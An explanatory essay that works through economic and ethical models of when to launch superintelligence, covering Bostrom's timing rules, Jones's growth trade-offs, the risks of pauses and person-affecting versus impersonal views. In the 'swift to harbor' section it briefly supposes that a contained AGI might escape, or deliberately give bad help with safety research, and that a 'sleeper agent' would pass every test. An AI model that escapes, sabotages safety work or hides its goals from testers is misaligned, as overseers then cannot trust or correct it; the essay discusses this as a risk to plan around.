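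The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Economists typically value the life of a 40-year-old American at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years they might have left. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If AI produces 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. People should therefore keep using AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of their consumption.

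How rich that is depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. When risk aversion is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life is then a constant plus the natural logarithm of consumption. For that value to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

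When risk aversion is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. This value reaches 10 when c is 11/7, so consumption has to rise by only 57%. That takes about 4.5 years and carries a total risk of about 4%. These results match Jones's.

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
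| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The first two rows differ so much because they make different assumptions about whether there is a limit to how much well-being money can provide. With logarithmic utility there is no limit, so becoming 55 times richer is a huge improvement. With risk aversion of 2, the formula implies that the average American already has six sevenths of the well-being that any amount of consumption could provide, so risking that for part of the remaining seventh makes sense only if the risk is small. The choice facing Growiec and Prettner's benevolent planner also depended on whether such a limit exists.

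Jones calls his extinction rates "completely made up", and the results are very sensitive to them. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of American life is already worth more than five years of consumption, so people should stop immediately, even with logarithmic utility. People in poor countries might reasonably disagree, because someone with the same logarithmic preferences but a tenth of American consumption would value a year of life at about 3.7 years of consumption, and should want to continue for about 13 years.

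Jones also simplifies this model by having all the growth and danger arrive at once, so a "year" in it measures how much AI people use. In his second model, growth takes time, but the extinction risk comes all at once, when people adopt the technology. He compares 10% growth with the 2% growth that would happen anyway. With risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, that limit would rise only to 7.1%. But if AI produced 10% growth and also cut the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit would be 29%.

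Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", whereas extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. In both economic models and in Bostrom's test, the case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on AI improving medicine. People who think AI will mainly make us richer should accept a risk of a few percent at most, unless they think money can go on improving lives indefinitely.

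### Could medicine manage without superintelligence?

Bostrom's test compares 1,400 years with superintelligence to 40 years without it. One reader on LessWrong complained that he models the progress of AI safety in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives on its own. Suppose there is a 20% chance that ordinary research would soon give people the full 1,400 years. The average without superintelligence is then

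0.2 × 1,400 + 0.8 × 40 = 312 years

and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 78%. If the chance is 50%, the limit is 49%. The objection weakens the test without overturning it, at least for people who think the risk of extinction is moderate.

Progress in extending life matters more to people who are willing to build superintelligence eventually, because a longer life gives them time to wait. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine, or in cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later), would be a good reason to take AI more slowly. If we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he argues, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, since people would face no more risk of dying in that time than they now face in less than ten years. However, he points out that longevity research has been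 slow so far and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

Matthew Barnett doubts that even very good medical AI could reverse ageing by itself. Spending more on medical research in 1925 wouldn't have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners depended on advances in other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects AI that can do a wide variety of jobs to improve health much more than a specialised system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also argues that the same abilities make general AI both useful and dangerous, so we can't have the benefits without some of the risk. Barnett compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880. He works at an AI company, Mechanize, and acknowledges that he stands to profit from AI, but says he formed his views before he had that financial interest.

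Barnett is probably right that a cure for ageing would need more than clever biology. But the MRI example also weakens the case for expecting superintelligence to cure ageing quickly, because a superintelligence trying to make an MRI scanner in 1925 would have had to build the helium plants as well.

### How soon the benefits would arrive

Drug trials take time however clever the AI is, and a treatment meant to add centuries to people's lives might have side effects that take decades to appear. Bostrom similarly thinks that AI just short of AGI is unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach people around the world. Yet in his main models, the death rate drops as soon as superintelligence launches.

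His implicit reply is that superintelligence would speed up medicine far more than anything before it. For example, it might propose fewer drugs that fail, or find early signs of whether a treatment is working. That would shorten the process, but it would probably still take time. In an essay that Haggstrom describes, Dario Amodei imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. Even under that optimistic forecast, people would go on dying during those ten years.

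A lag before the treatments arrive makes little difference to the average in the build-or-never test. If they took 20 years to arrive and the yearly risk of death stayed constant until then, about 61% of people would live to receive them, and the highest acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 95%.

The lag matters much more to the old and the sick, though. Bostrom argues that they should want superintelligence sooner than everyone else, because they have less to lose and may die waiting. If superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life, then by the build-or-never test, a 20-year-old with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 25%, and an 85-year-old with five years left should accept up to 80%. But if the treatments take ten years to arrive, the 85-year-old will probably die before then, having taken the risk without getting the benefit.

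Delay would still lead to deaths if treatments lagged behind superintelligence, just as it would if they spread slowly. If the lag were always 20 years, a year's delay would lead to roughly as many deaths as with no lag, but they would come 20 years later and wouldn't include the 170,000 people who will die today. Fewer people would die if researchers could use the extra year, and the AI they already had, to get some of the trials and factories ready.

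### Is a longer average life enough?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his test could also stand for the share of the population that dies when superintelligence launches. A LessWrong reader pointed out that if we killed 97% of people and the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, which is more than 40. This is an improvement by the test's arithmetic, but nearly everyone would consider it an atrocity.

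Bostrom answers that he meant only to show that launching would increase life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is "acceptable". He made this point because some opponents of AI had claimed or implied the opposite. The simple model leaves out fairness and people's dislike of gambling with their lives, though he adds some of these considerations later. He also thinks that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes are the same. The killing would also leave a few people with enormously long lives and everyone else with nothing, while extinction would at least treat everyone equally.

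These replies are reasonable, but making them means conceding most of the point. If a policy can raise average life expectancy and still be monstrous, we can't decide whether to launch from life expectancy alone. The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is also fairly weak when the people launching it believe it will probably kill everyone. Jones acknowledges a similar weakness in his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this could lower the risk they should accept.

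An average can also hide who gets the benefits. Suppose that only the richest 10% of people can afford the treatments and everyone else still has 40 years left. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, so the test would allow a risk of up to 77%. But the other 90% would be risking their lives with nothing to gain unless the launch helped them in some other way.

Haggstrom objects that people care about more than how long and how pleasantly they will live. He cares about future generations, for instance, which Bostrom's analysis leaves out. He doubts that the average person, if asked, would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and he thinks most would find the question crazy. Another reader noted that societies put almost no effort into radical life extension, which is odd if people want it as much as Bostrom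 assumes.

Some people believe that a human life is more or less complete at about 70, and that further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and agrees that it would justify waiting much longer for AI. But he thinks people who hold it confuse age with the problems that now come with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing abilities, which a real cure for ageing would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but much weaker evidence of how anyone would value a 900th year.

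Bostrom argues that concern for other people roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. This argument only works for people who are alive now. In the LessWrong discussion, he says he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complex moral position.

Haggstrom's other main complaint is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a launch would affect eight billion people, including those who had refused. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. When a LessWrong reader made a similar criticism, Bostrom replied that one can work out the risks and benefits of an operation to help the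 patient decide, and that this is separate from the question of who should decide. He is right that these are separate questions, but anyone who takes the surgery analogy seriously should also accept the patient's right to refuse, even when the surgeon has weighed the risks and benefits correctly.

### The price of one year

The build-or-never test measures what people would lose by giving up superintelligence for good, which is much more than they would lose by waiting one more year. Few people are asking to give it up permanently, and even Yudkowsky and Soares, according to Bostrom, seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay.

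At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Bostrom's models of when to launch advanced AI use 2.5%, more than three times as much. He assumes everyone has the same yearly risk of death regardless of age, and that risk has to be 2.5% for people to have an average of 40 years left. But most people who die are old, and a typical 30-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next few years. The models therefore exaggerate how many people would die during a short delay, though by less as the delay gets longer.

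Lost growth is harder to compare with lives, but Jones's method allows a rough comparison. If AI would raise growth from 2% a year to 10%, a one-year delay leaves people nearly 8% poorer in every later year for as long as the fast growth lasts. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, losing 8% of consumption is about as bad as a 1.3% chance of losing everything. The loss matters less as people get richer.

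For someone who expects both a cure for ageing and 10% economic growth, a year's delay is about as bad as a 2% chance of extinction, counting only people alive today. That person should want the delay only if it would lower the risk by more than about two percentage points. Someone who expects no cure, and thinks AI will raise growth only from 2% to 3%, would need a reduction of less than 0.2 points to justify the same delay.

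## How much safety a delay buys

Suppose that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If launching superintelligence today would carry a 50% chance of extinction, a year's delay lowers that chance by five percentage points. If the risk today is 5%, the same delay lowers it by only half a point. Someone who thinks a year's delay is about as bad as a 2% chance of extinction should wait in the first case and launch in the second. In the first case, each further year of delay lowers the risk by less, and once the risk falls to 20%, another year is no longer worth it. So people who agree that humanity should build superintelligence can still disagree about when to launch it.

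### When to stop waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* turns this reasoning into a rule that counts only the expected remaining years of life of people alive today. Let p be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and let r be the continuous yearly rate at which safety work lowers p. Before the launch, everyone has a yearly chance m₀ of dying. After a successful launch, that chance falls to a much smaller m₁, so people alive then can expect to live another 1/m₁ years.

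A year of waiting makes the launch safer, which is worth r × p × 1/m₁ years of life to the average person, and people also get to live through the year itself. The cost is that a share m₀ of people die before the launch, which would have given each of them (1 − p) × 1/m₁ years on average. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the benefits equal the cost:

(r × p)/m₁ + 1 = m₀ × (1 − p)/m₁

Multiplying both sides by m₁ and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

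p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Bostrom uses the same life expectancies as in the build-or-never test, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and

p = (0.0250 − 0.0007)/(0.0250 + 0.1054) ≈ 18.6%

Anyone who puts the risk below 18.6% should launch immediately. Someone who puts it at 50% should wait 9.4 years for it to fall to 18.6%, and someone who puts it at 20% should wait eight months.

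| Risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both shorten the optimal wait. If researchers remove 90% of the risk each year, hardly any is left after two years. If they remove 1% a year, a year's wait takes only half a point off a 50% risk, while 2.5% of people die. Starting from a 50% risk, the optimal wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when safety work removes 7–8% of the risk each year. Below about 2.3% a year, the optimal wait is zero. So by this rule, someone who thinks alignment research is making almost no progress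 can have as little reason to wait as someone who thinks the problem is nearly solved.

Haggstrom describes the paper as an argument for accelerationism. That fairly describes its advice to people who put the risk at 5%, but few people would call a nine-year wait accelerationist.

The results depend heavily on the death rate. The rule compares launching now with waiting slightly longer, so it should use the current rate of 0.75% a year rather than Bostrom's 2.5%. This lowers the risk at which to launch from 18.6% to 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait increases from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure is somewhat less than 11 years, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older.

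Bostrom's own variations change this case less. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the wait at a starting risk of 20% rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, they should launch at once. But a better future can justify only so much risk, because it increases what people would lose by dying as well as what they lose by waiting. With the same 3% discount and 10% safety progress, people should wait whenever the risk is above 34%, even if life after the launch would be infinitely good.

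### Two people who both say 20%

Bostrom's rule leaves out future generations. He cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the goal is humanity's survival instead. Deaths from old age are no reason to hurry in this model, because humanity survives them. The reason to hurry is the yearly background risk of existential catastrophe, h. Binder assumes that a successful launch would permanently end this risk and that a failed one would end humanity.

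A year of waiting lowers the launch risk by r × p. It also brings a probability h of losing the 1 − p chance that the launch would have succeeded. The two are equal when

r × p = h × (1 − p)

p = h/(h + r)

Suppose that Anna and Ben both think a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and that safety work will remove 10% of the remaining risk each year. Anna expects humanity to do fairly well without advanced AI and estimates the background risk at 0.1% a year. She should launch when the launch risk has fallen to 0.9%, which takes 29 years. Ben estimates the background risk at 1% a year, so he should launch at 8.7%, which takes about eight years.

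| Humanity's chance of surviving | If Anna is right about background risk | If Ben is right |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 80% | 80% |
| Launch after 8 years | 91% | 84% |
| Launch after 29 years | 96% | 74% |

Anna and Ben have the same P(doom), the same confidence in safety research and the same goal, but Ben wants superintelligence 21 years sooner because he is more pessimistic about a world without it. If he is right about that world, Anna's plan is worse than launching today. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be right should prefer Ben's date to Anna's, though a date a few years after Ben's would be better than either.

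The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives some support to Anna. If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median forecasts are a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that AI causes one. That leaves roughly five percentage points for all other causes, or about 0.07% a year. Subtracting medians is crude, but most disasters of that size wouldn't be existential, so the existential risk from other causes is probably lower.

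Background risk may not stay constant, though. Bostrom worries that AI just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a war. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish "state risk", which comes from living with a dangerous level of technology, from "transition risk", which comes from moving to a new one. If all the danger were state risk, slowing down would make humanity less likely to survive, because humanity would spend longer at each dangerous level on the way to a safer one. An early essay, *Differential technological development: some early thinking*, similarly used a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks to conclude that getting advanced AI sooner could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks. In Binder's model, the danger of the launch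 is transition risk, and time spent on safety can reduce it.

Governments can have more reason to hurry than humanity does. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put the yearly risk to its own survival at 1%, even if Anna is right about the risk to humanity. It would then launch advanced AI when the risk from launching was 8.7%, while Anna would still want to wait more than 20 years.

Better safety research might not reduce the risk at launch by much. Suppose a discovery immediately cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. The government would then launch after 16 months instead of eight years, and everyone would still face a launch risk of 8.7%. *Notes on risk compensation* uses AI to illustrate a general effect, in which people take more risks when safety improves. It leaves open how large the effect would be for AI.

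### Comparing routes to advanced AI

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks people should compare different routes to advanced AI. Instead, they often hear that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 30% chance of creating a wonderful future, and ask whether the good outweighs the bad. She compares this to driving to a new job at 200 miles an hour. You might accept a 10% chance of a fatal crash for a 30% chance that the job transforms your life, but you could also get to the job by driving at a normal speed. Grace thinks people who give a P(doom) should therefore say which route to advanced AI they are assuming, and that those who expect AI to bring utopia should be especially unwilling to take a careless one.

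Bostrom's build-or-never test is open to this criticism. His timing models do better because they compare launches on different dates, but routes to advanced AI can also differ in what kind of AI people build, who builds it and how carefully, and some of those differences might add little delay.

One reply to Grace is that many people will die before advanced AI arrives if the delay is long enough. That is true of the very old and the seriously ill, but only about 8% of the people alive today will die in the next ten years. If building advanced AI quickly carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, waiting ten years gives the average person a better chance of living to benefit from it, as long as the delay reduces that risk to below about 13%.

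Another reply is that AI development can't be slowed to the equivalent of a normal driving speed, because trying could leave the technology to less responsible developers. One of Grace's readers thought that unusually thoughtful policies might halve the risk, but that the result would still resemble reckless driving. Even so, halving a 20% risk would be worth a delay of more than a decade to the average person alive today. It is harder to say whether governments and companies could carry out such policies.

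Both replies, like the disagreement between Anna and Ben, are about what the alternatives to the current route are like. People who expect the alternatives to be bad can favour a gamble that looks reckless, while people who expect better plans to come along can reject a gamble with fairly good odds.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom suggests that the world should move quickly until AGI exists and then be ready to pause before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His reason is that safety work may go fastest just after AGI becomes available. Until then, researchers have to guess how the system will work and practise on weaker ones. Once they have it, they can run it in a closed environment, look for ways it fails, correct it while slowly increasing its abilities, and use it to help with the research. He expects this "safety windfall" to shrink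 as researchers solve the easier problems.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* illustrates this with rates of progress that Bostrom chose himself. Here is one of his schedules, with the share of the original risk that remains.

| Time after AGI becomes available | Risk removed, as a yearly rate | Original risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 70% |
| Next year | 25% | 52% |
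| Next five years | 5% | 40% |
| After that | 2% | Falls slowly |

The first 16 months of a pause remove almost half the risk, and the next five years remove only another eighth of the original risk. Under Bostrom's assumptions, people who put the initial risk at 20% or 50% should therefore pause for 16 months and launch when progress slows. Those who put it at 5% should pause for 3.6 months, and those who put it at 80% should pause for over six years.

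The advice to be "swift" goes further than opposing an early pause, because it also favors reaching AGI sooner. Suppose that AGI is ten years away and that safety work will remove 5% of the risk each year until it arrives. Given the choice, someone who puts the initial risk at 20% would rather have AGI immediately, pause for 16 months and then launch superintelligence. It would arrive nine years sooner than if this person had waited for AGI, but the risk at launch would be about 10.5% instead of 8.3%.

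Ben would accept that bargain and Anna wouldn't, because nine years of background risk come to almost nine points for him and less than one for her. On the schedule in the table, Ben should launch after 16 months and Anna after about 33 years, so "slow to berth" can describe either a short delay or one that lasts a generation. In the LessWrong discussion, Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the slogan as loose support for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

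The windfall is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that people can safely keep an AGI while they study it. The system might escape, or someone might steal it. If it has the wrong goals, it might also deliberately give bad help with the safety research. Under the plan, a company would also have to stop just when its system has become most valuable. Bostrom says the leading developer is only a few months ahead now. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a rival that is six months behind and would need a year to catch up if the leader paused alone, so it would catch up before the 16-month pause ended.

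A pause can also give researchers time to find out how dangerous the system is. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows the risk at first, and seven values from 1% to 99% are equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so repeated passes favor launching early and repeated failures favor waiting. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing leaves people better off in both scenarios.

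However, the model assumes that a dangerous system will often fail tests. A "sleeper agent" of the kind Alexander fears would pass every time, and each pass would make people more confident about launching it.

### How a pause can backfire

All these calculations assume that risk falls during a delay. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, several of which could raise the risk. For example, companies might stop training larger models while chips and algorithms went on improving. When the pause ended, developers could leap to much more capable systems, and the world would have had no chance to get used to the ones in between. A two-year pause that lowers the risk from 20% to 16% does more harm than good if the rush afterwards adds five percentage points.

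A pause might also move the work somewhere worse. Development could continue in secret or in less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift it to the military, which might care more about weapons and less about openness. And if a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to support one later, when it would be more useful.

Bostrom also fears a pause that never ends. The people with power over a launch might keep putting it off, like a swimmer who hesitates at the edge of cold water and always decides to go in later. This could happen even if each of them were perfectly rational, because they are seldom very old or very ill and so would personally lose little by waiting, as would whoever replaces them. How bad this would be depends on how much someone thinks the world needs superintelligence, so Ben would have more to fear from it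 than Anna.

Bostrom considers three ways to pause.

| Who pauses | Main attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, alone | The pause ends by itself when a rival catches up | Too little time if the race is close |
| Companies under one government's orders | The pause can last longer | Military exemptions, bureaucracy, or a halt that goes on too long |
| Countries that sign an agreement | Developers have fewer places to move to | Cheating, a permanent ban, or oppressive global enforcement |

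He finds the first relatively attractive. He also thinks the United States and China might manage a short halt to large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

The list is a good argument against treating a political pause as simply extra time. But Bostrom gives no probabilities, so we can't judge from it whether a pause would do more harm than good. Some of the dangers, such as military control and rivalry between countries, could also grow without a pause. Most of the others depend on how governments design the pause and when they start it.

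### Can anyone measure the rate of safety progress?

The least certain number in all these models is r, the rate of safety progress. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Gan instead infers r from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, which published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026.

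The group's worked example starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering. At full speed, companies need 18 months to get from there to an AI that beats top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped that risk, the chance of catastrophe would be about 40%. Gan treats the safer case as a one-year pause at the start and asks how productive safety research must be to lower the chance from 75% to about 40%.

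The calculation adds up the danger from month to month. A total danger of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to H = 1.386. If each month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger, a year's work leaves about 36% of it, or 0.493. Living with the first AI during the extra year adds 0.018, which brings the total to 0.511:

1 − e^(−0.511) ≈ 40%

The 8.3% is therefore a number that connects one guess to another, not a measurement. If safety research were half as productive, the same equation would give a 57% risk after a year's pause. If the research achieved nothing, the risk would be 76%, slightly higher than with no pause.

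This uncertainty greatly affects how long people should wait. Cutting the risk from 75% to 40% in a year removes about 47% of it. The table shows the results of Bostrom's rule if that rate continues and if progress is slower.

| Rate of safety progress | Risk removed each year | Wait from 75% |
|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 47% | 4.8 years |
| Half as fast | 27% | 7.5 years |
| A tenth as fast | 6% | 16 years |
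| A hundredth as fast | 0.6% | None |

In July, the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By Bostrom's rule, a delay of that length makes sense for someone who puts the risk at 75% if safety research is fairly slow, but not if it is very fast or almost useless. By Binder's rule, which also protects future generations, the delay could make sense even if safety research is faster.

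Not knowing the rate also makes it hard for governments to promise both safety and speed. Gan imagines a regulator who wants to keep the danger in every month below a fixed ceiling and allow at most a year's delay, so that a rival can't overtake. Without any safety research, the final AI in the worked example would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the estimated productivity, each halving would take 2.9 months even with all of a company's computing power, and all of them together would take about 17 months. The regulator would allow 30 months for development, the original 18 plus the year's delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, the halvings would take longer than that, and no plan could keep both promises.

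Under Gan's suggested plan, the company would spend a year using all its computing power for safety, then follow its original development path a year late. Its computing power would quadruple in that year, so it could use an eighth of its computers for development instead of half, and the rest for more safety research. The plan works only if productivity is at least 69% of the estimate, and at 69% the chance of catastrophe would be 8%. Customers would get nothing until development finished, and would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

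Putting more resources into safety research can only partly substitute for time. Gan assumes that multiplying safety research's share of computing power by 20 makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

Surveys of P(doom) can't show how much safety a delay would add. Someone who expects good safety research over the next decade has already included it in their estimate, so the estimate needn't fall when the research succeeds. Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in tests, but halving that rate may not halve the chance of catastrophe, especially one caused by a later, much more capable system. Dario Amodei argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism, but doesn't think it gives regulators a number they can rely on.

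## Whose interests count: people alive now or everyone who might live

People can agree on every number in the timing models and still disagree about when to launch superintelligence, because they count different people's interests. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone and a launch in ten years a 15% risk, a successful launch would cure ageing, and nothing else threatens humanity. About 8% of the people alive today would die during the wait. Launching now gives the average person an 80% chance of living to benefit, while waiting gives them 0.92 × 0.85, or about 78%. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore launch now. But waiting raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 85%, so someone who also counts all the generations that could follow should wait.

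The first person holds a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. If a couple could have a happy child but decide not to, the world is no worse on this view, because nobody missed out. The second person holds an impersonal view, on which the lives of all possible future people count too, including those whose existence depends on our choices. On that view, the child's happiness would have made the world better, so the couple has a reason to have the child, though their other reasons might outweigh it.

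EJT (2024) writes in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* that if adding happy people to the world is neutral, the effective altruism movement is probably spending far too much on reducing existential risk, but if it isn't, the movement and the rest of the world are probably spending far too little.

### "Astronomical Waste"

The best-known impersonal argument about delay begins as an argument for hurrying. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars, and if each supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If each person lived for a century, or about three billion seconds, every second of delay in settling those stars would lose more than ten trillion lives. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated minds, the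 loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though the reason for speed can seem overwhelming. Anything we do now could delay the settling of space by years or decades, but galaxies last for billions of years. If the good future would last a billion years, a ten-year delay loses a hundred-millionth of it. Adding one percentage point to the risk of never getting there loses a hundredth of it in expectation, as much as a delay of ten million years. Bostrom therefore says that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

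At that rate, even a tiny P(doom) can justify waiting. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project ended with a median estimate of 0.12%, and removing that risk would be worth a delay of more than a million years. The only strong reason to hurry is that delay might raise the total risk of existential catastrophe, for instance if background risk is high.

Bostrom's argument implies that a century's delay would be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by one in ten million, even though nearly everyone alive today would die during that century. The argument assumes that well-being, or at least some important part of it, adds up across people without limit, and that distant well-being counts about as much as well-being now.

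Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but later writers often use it to mean the loss from extinction, according to *Astronomical waste*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### What changed by 2026

Bostrom's 2026 paper surprised readers who knew this argument, but the last part of *Astronomical Waste* already says that a person-affecting utilitarian should reach a different conclusion. If nobody alive today will live to see the settling of space, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a harm in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. If there is even a 1% chance that some of them will, they could gain enormously, so the utilitarian has to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger that people die of old age first. Bostrom wrote that this should lead such a utilitarian to emphasise speed, and his 2026 paper mostly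 works out the numbers.

Bostrom regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a fuller morality. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares it to "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'", an imaginary assembly in which each moral theory has seats according to how plausible it is. In a note at the top of the paper, he says he had also planned to analyse the impersonal view but put that off for future work "which might never get done".

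One critic in the discussion complained that the paper often omits the condition that only existing people count, for instance when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence. The same critic said that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality. The complaint about wording is fair. The historical comparison is weaker, because earlier generations had nothing that offered even a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years, but it does show what the view would have required of them if they had.

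People who count only the living still have to decide how much weight to give each person. Many policy analysts give extra weight to people who are badly off, a position called prioritarianism. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that this favours launching sooner, because the badly off include not only the poor but also the old and the sick, who have the most reason to hurry. Bostrom says that people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich countries, even after allowing for age, although they are younger on average and so might be expected to prefer a later date.

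### Toby Ord on advancing progress

Advocates of faster progress usually argue that it makes life better for everyone who comes later. Toby Ord describes a gap in this argument in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research group Forethought. He imagines a burst of effort that puts science, the economy, institutions and morals a year ahead of where they would have been. Whether this helps depends on what eventually ends humanity.

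In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord measures the value of the future as the area under a curve of how well things are going at each moment. For example, if humanity has 100 years left and the quality of life rises by 1 each year, from 1 to 100, the total is 5,050. Advancing progress by a year means skipping the year at quality 1.

| What ends humanity | Quality of life, year by year | Total |
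|---|---|---|
| No burst of progress | 1 to 100 | 5,050 |
| Something with a fixed date, such as the sun burning out | 2 to 101 | 5,150 |
| Something that progress itself brings, such as a deadly invention | 2 to 100 | 5,049 |

If the date of humanity's end is fixed, advancing progress by a year replaces humanity's worst year with an extra year at the end that is better than any before it. If faster progress also brings the end a year closer, humanity loses the first year and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer.

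If superintelligence would kill everyone whenever people built it, building it a year earlier would remove a year of human history. On a person-affecting view, that loss counts for less, because the lost year would mostly have been lived by people who aren't born yet. Faster progress would also bring better medicine to people who would otherwise have died too soon for it.

Ord describes himself as a natural optimist and doesn't claim that progress is bad. His argument also doesn't apply directly to speeding up AI alone, because he assumes that everything advances together. He uses the term "differential progress" for cases where some fields advance more than others, and warns that if advancing everything would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, advancing the remaining parts would probably be even worse. Someone who thinks AI is the dangerous part could therefore want faster progress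 in morals and institutions but slower progress in AI.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) had also concluded that whether to speed up science depends mainly on the risk of extinction or a collapse of advanced civilisation. But it favoured the superforecasters' estimates, which put extinction risk too low to drive decisions, and recommended treating faster science and protection from new technologies as separate goals. That advice is reasonable for most of science but works less well for AI, where many experts put the risk at 5% or more. It also wouldn't satisfy someone who accepts Bostrom's exchange rate, because under it even a remote risk can decide the matter.

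### Discounting the future

In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, one commenter's first reaction was that Ord seems to assume a discount rate of zero. A pure discount rate makes later well-being count for less just because it is later. At 3% a year, a happy year a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a happy year today.

Discounting the future greatly weakens the impersonal argument for patience. Suppose that the good future would last forever and be equally valuable every year. Raising the chance of reaching it from 99% to 100% would then be worth a delay of only four months at a discount rate of 3%, or ten years at 0.1%. Bostrom's figure of ten million years requires a rate very close to zero.

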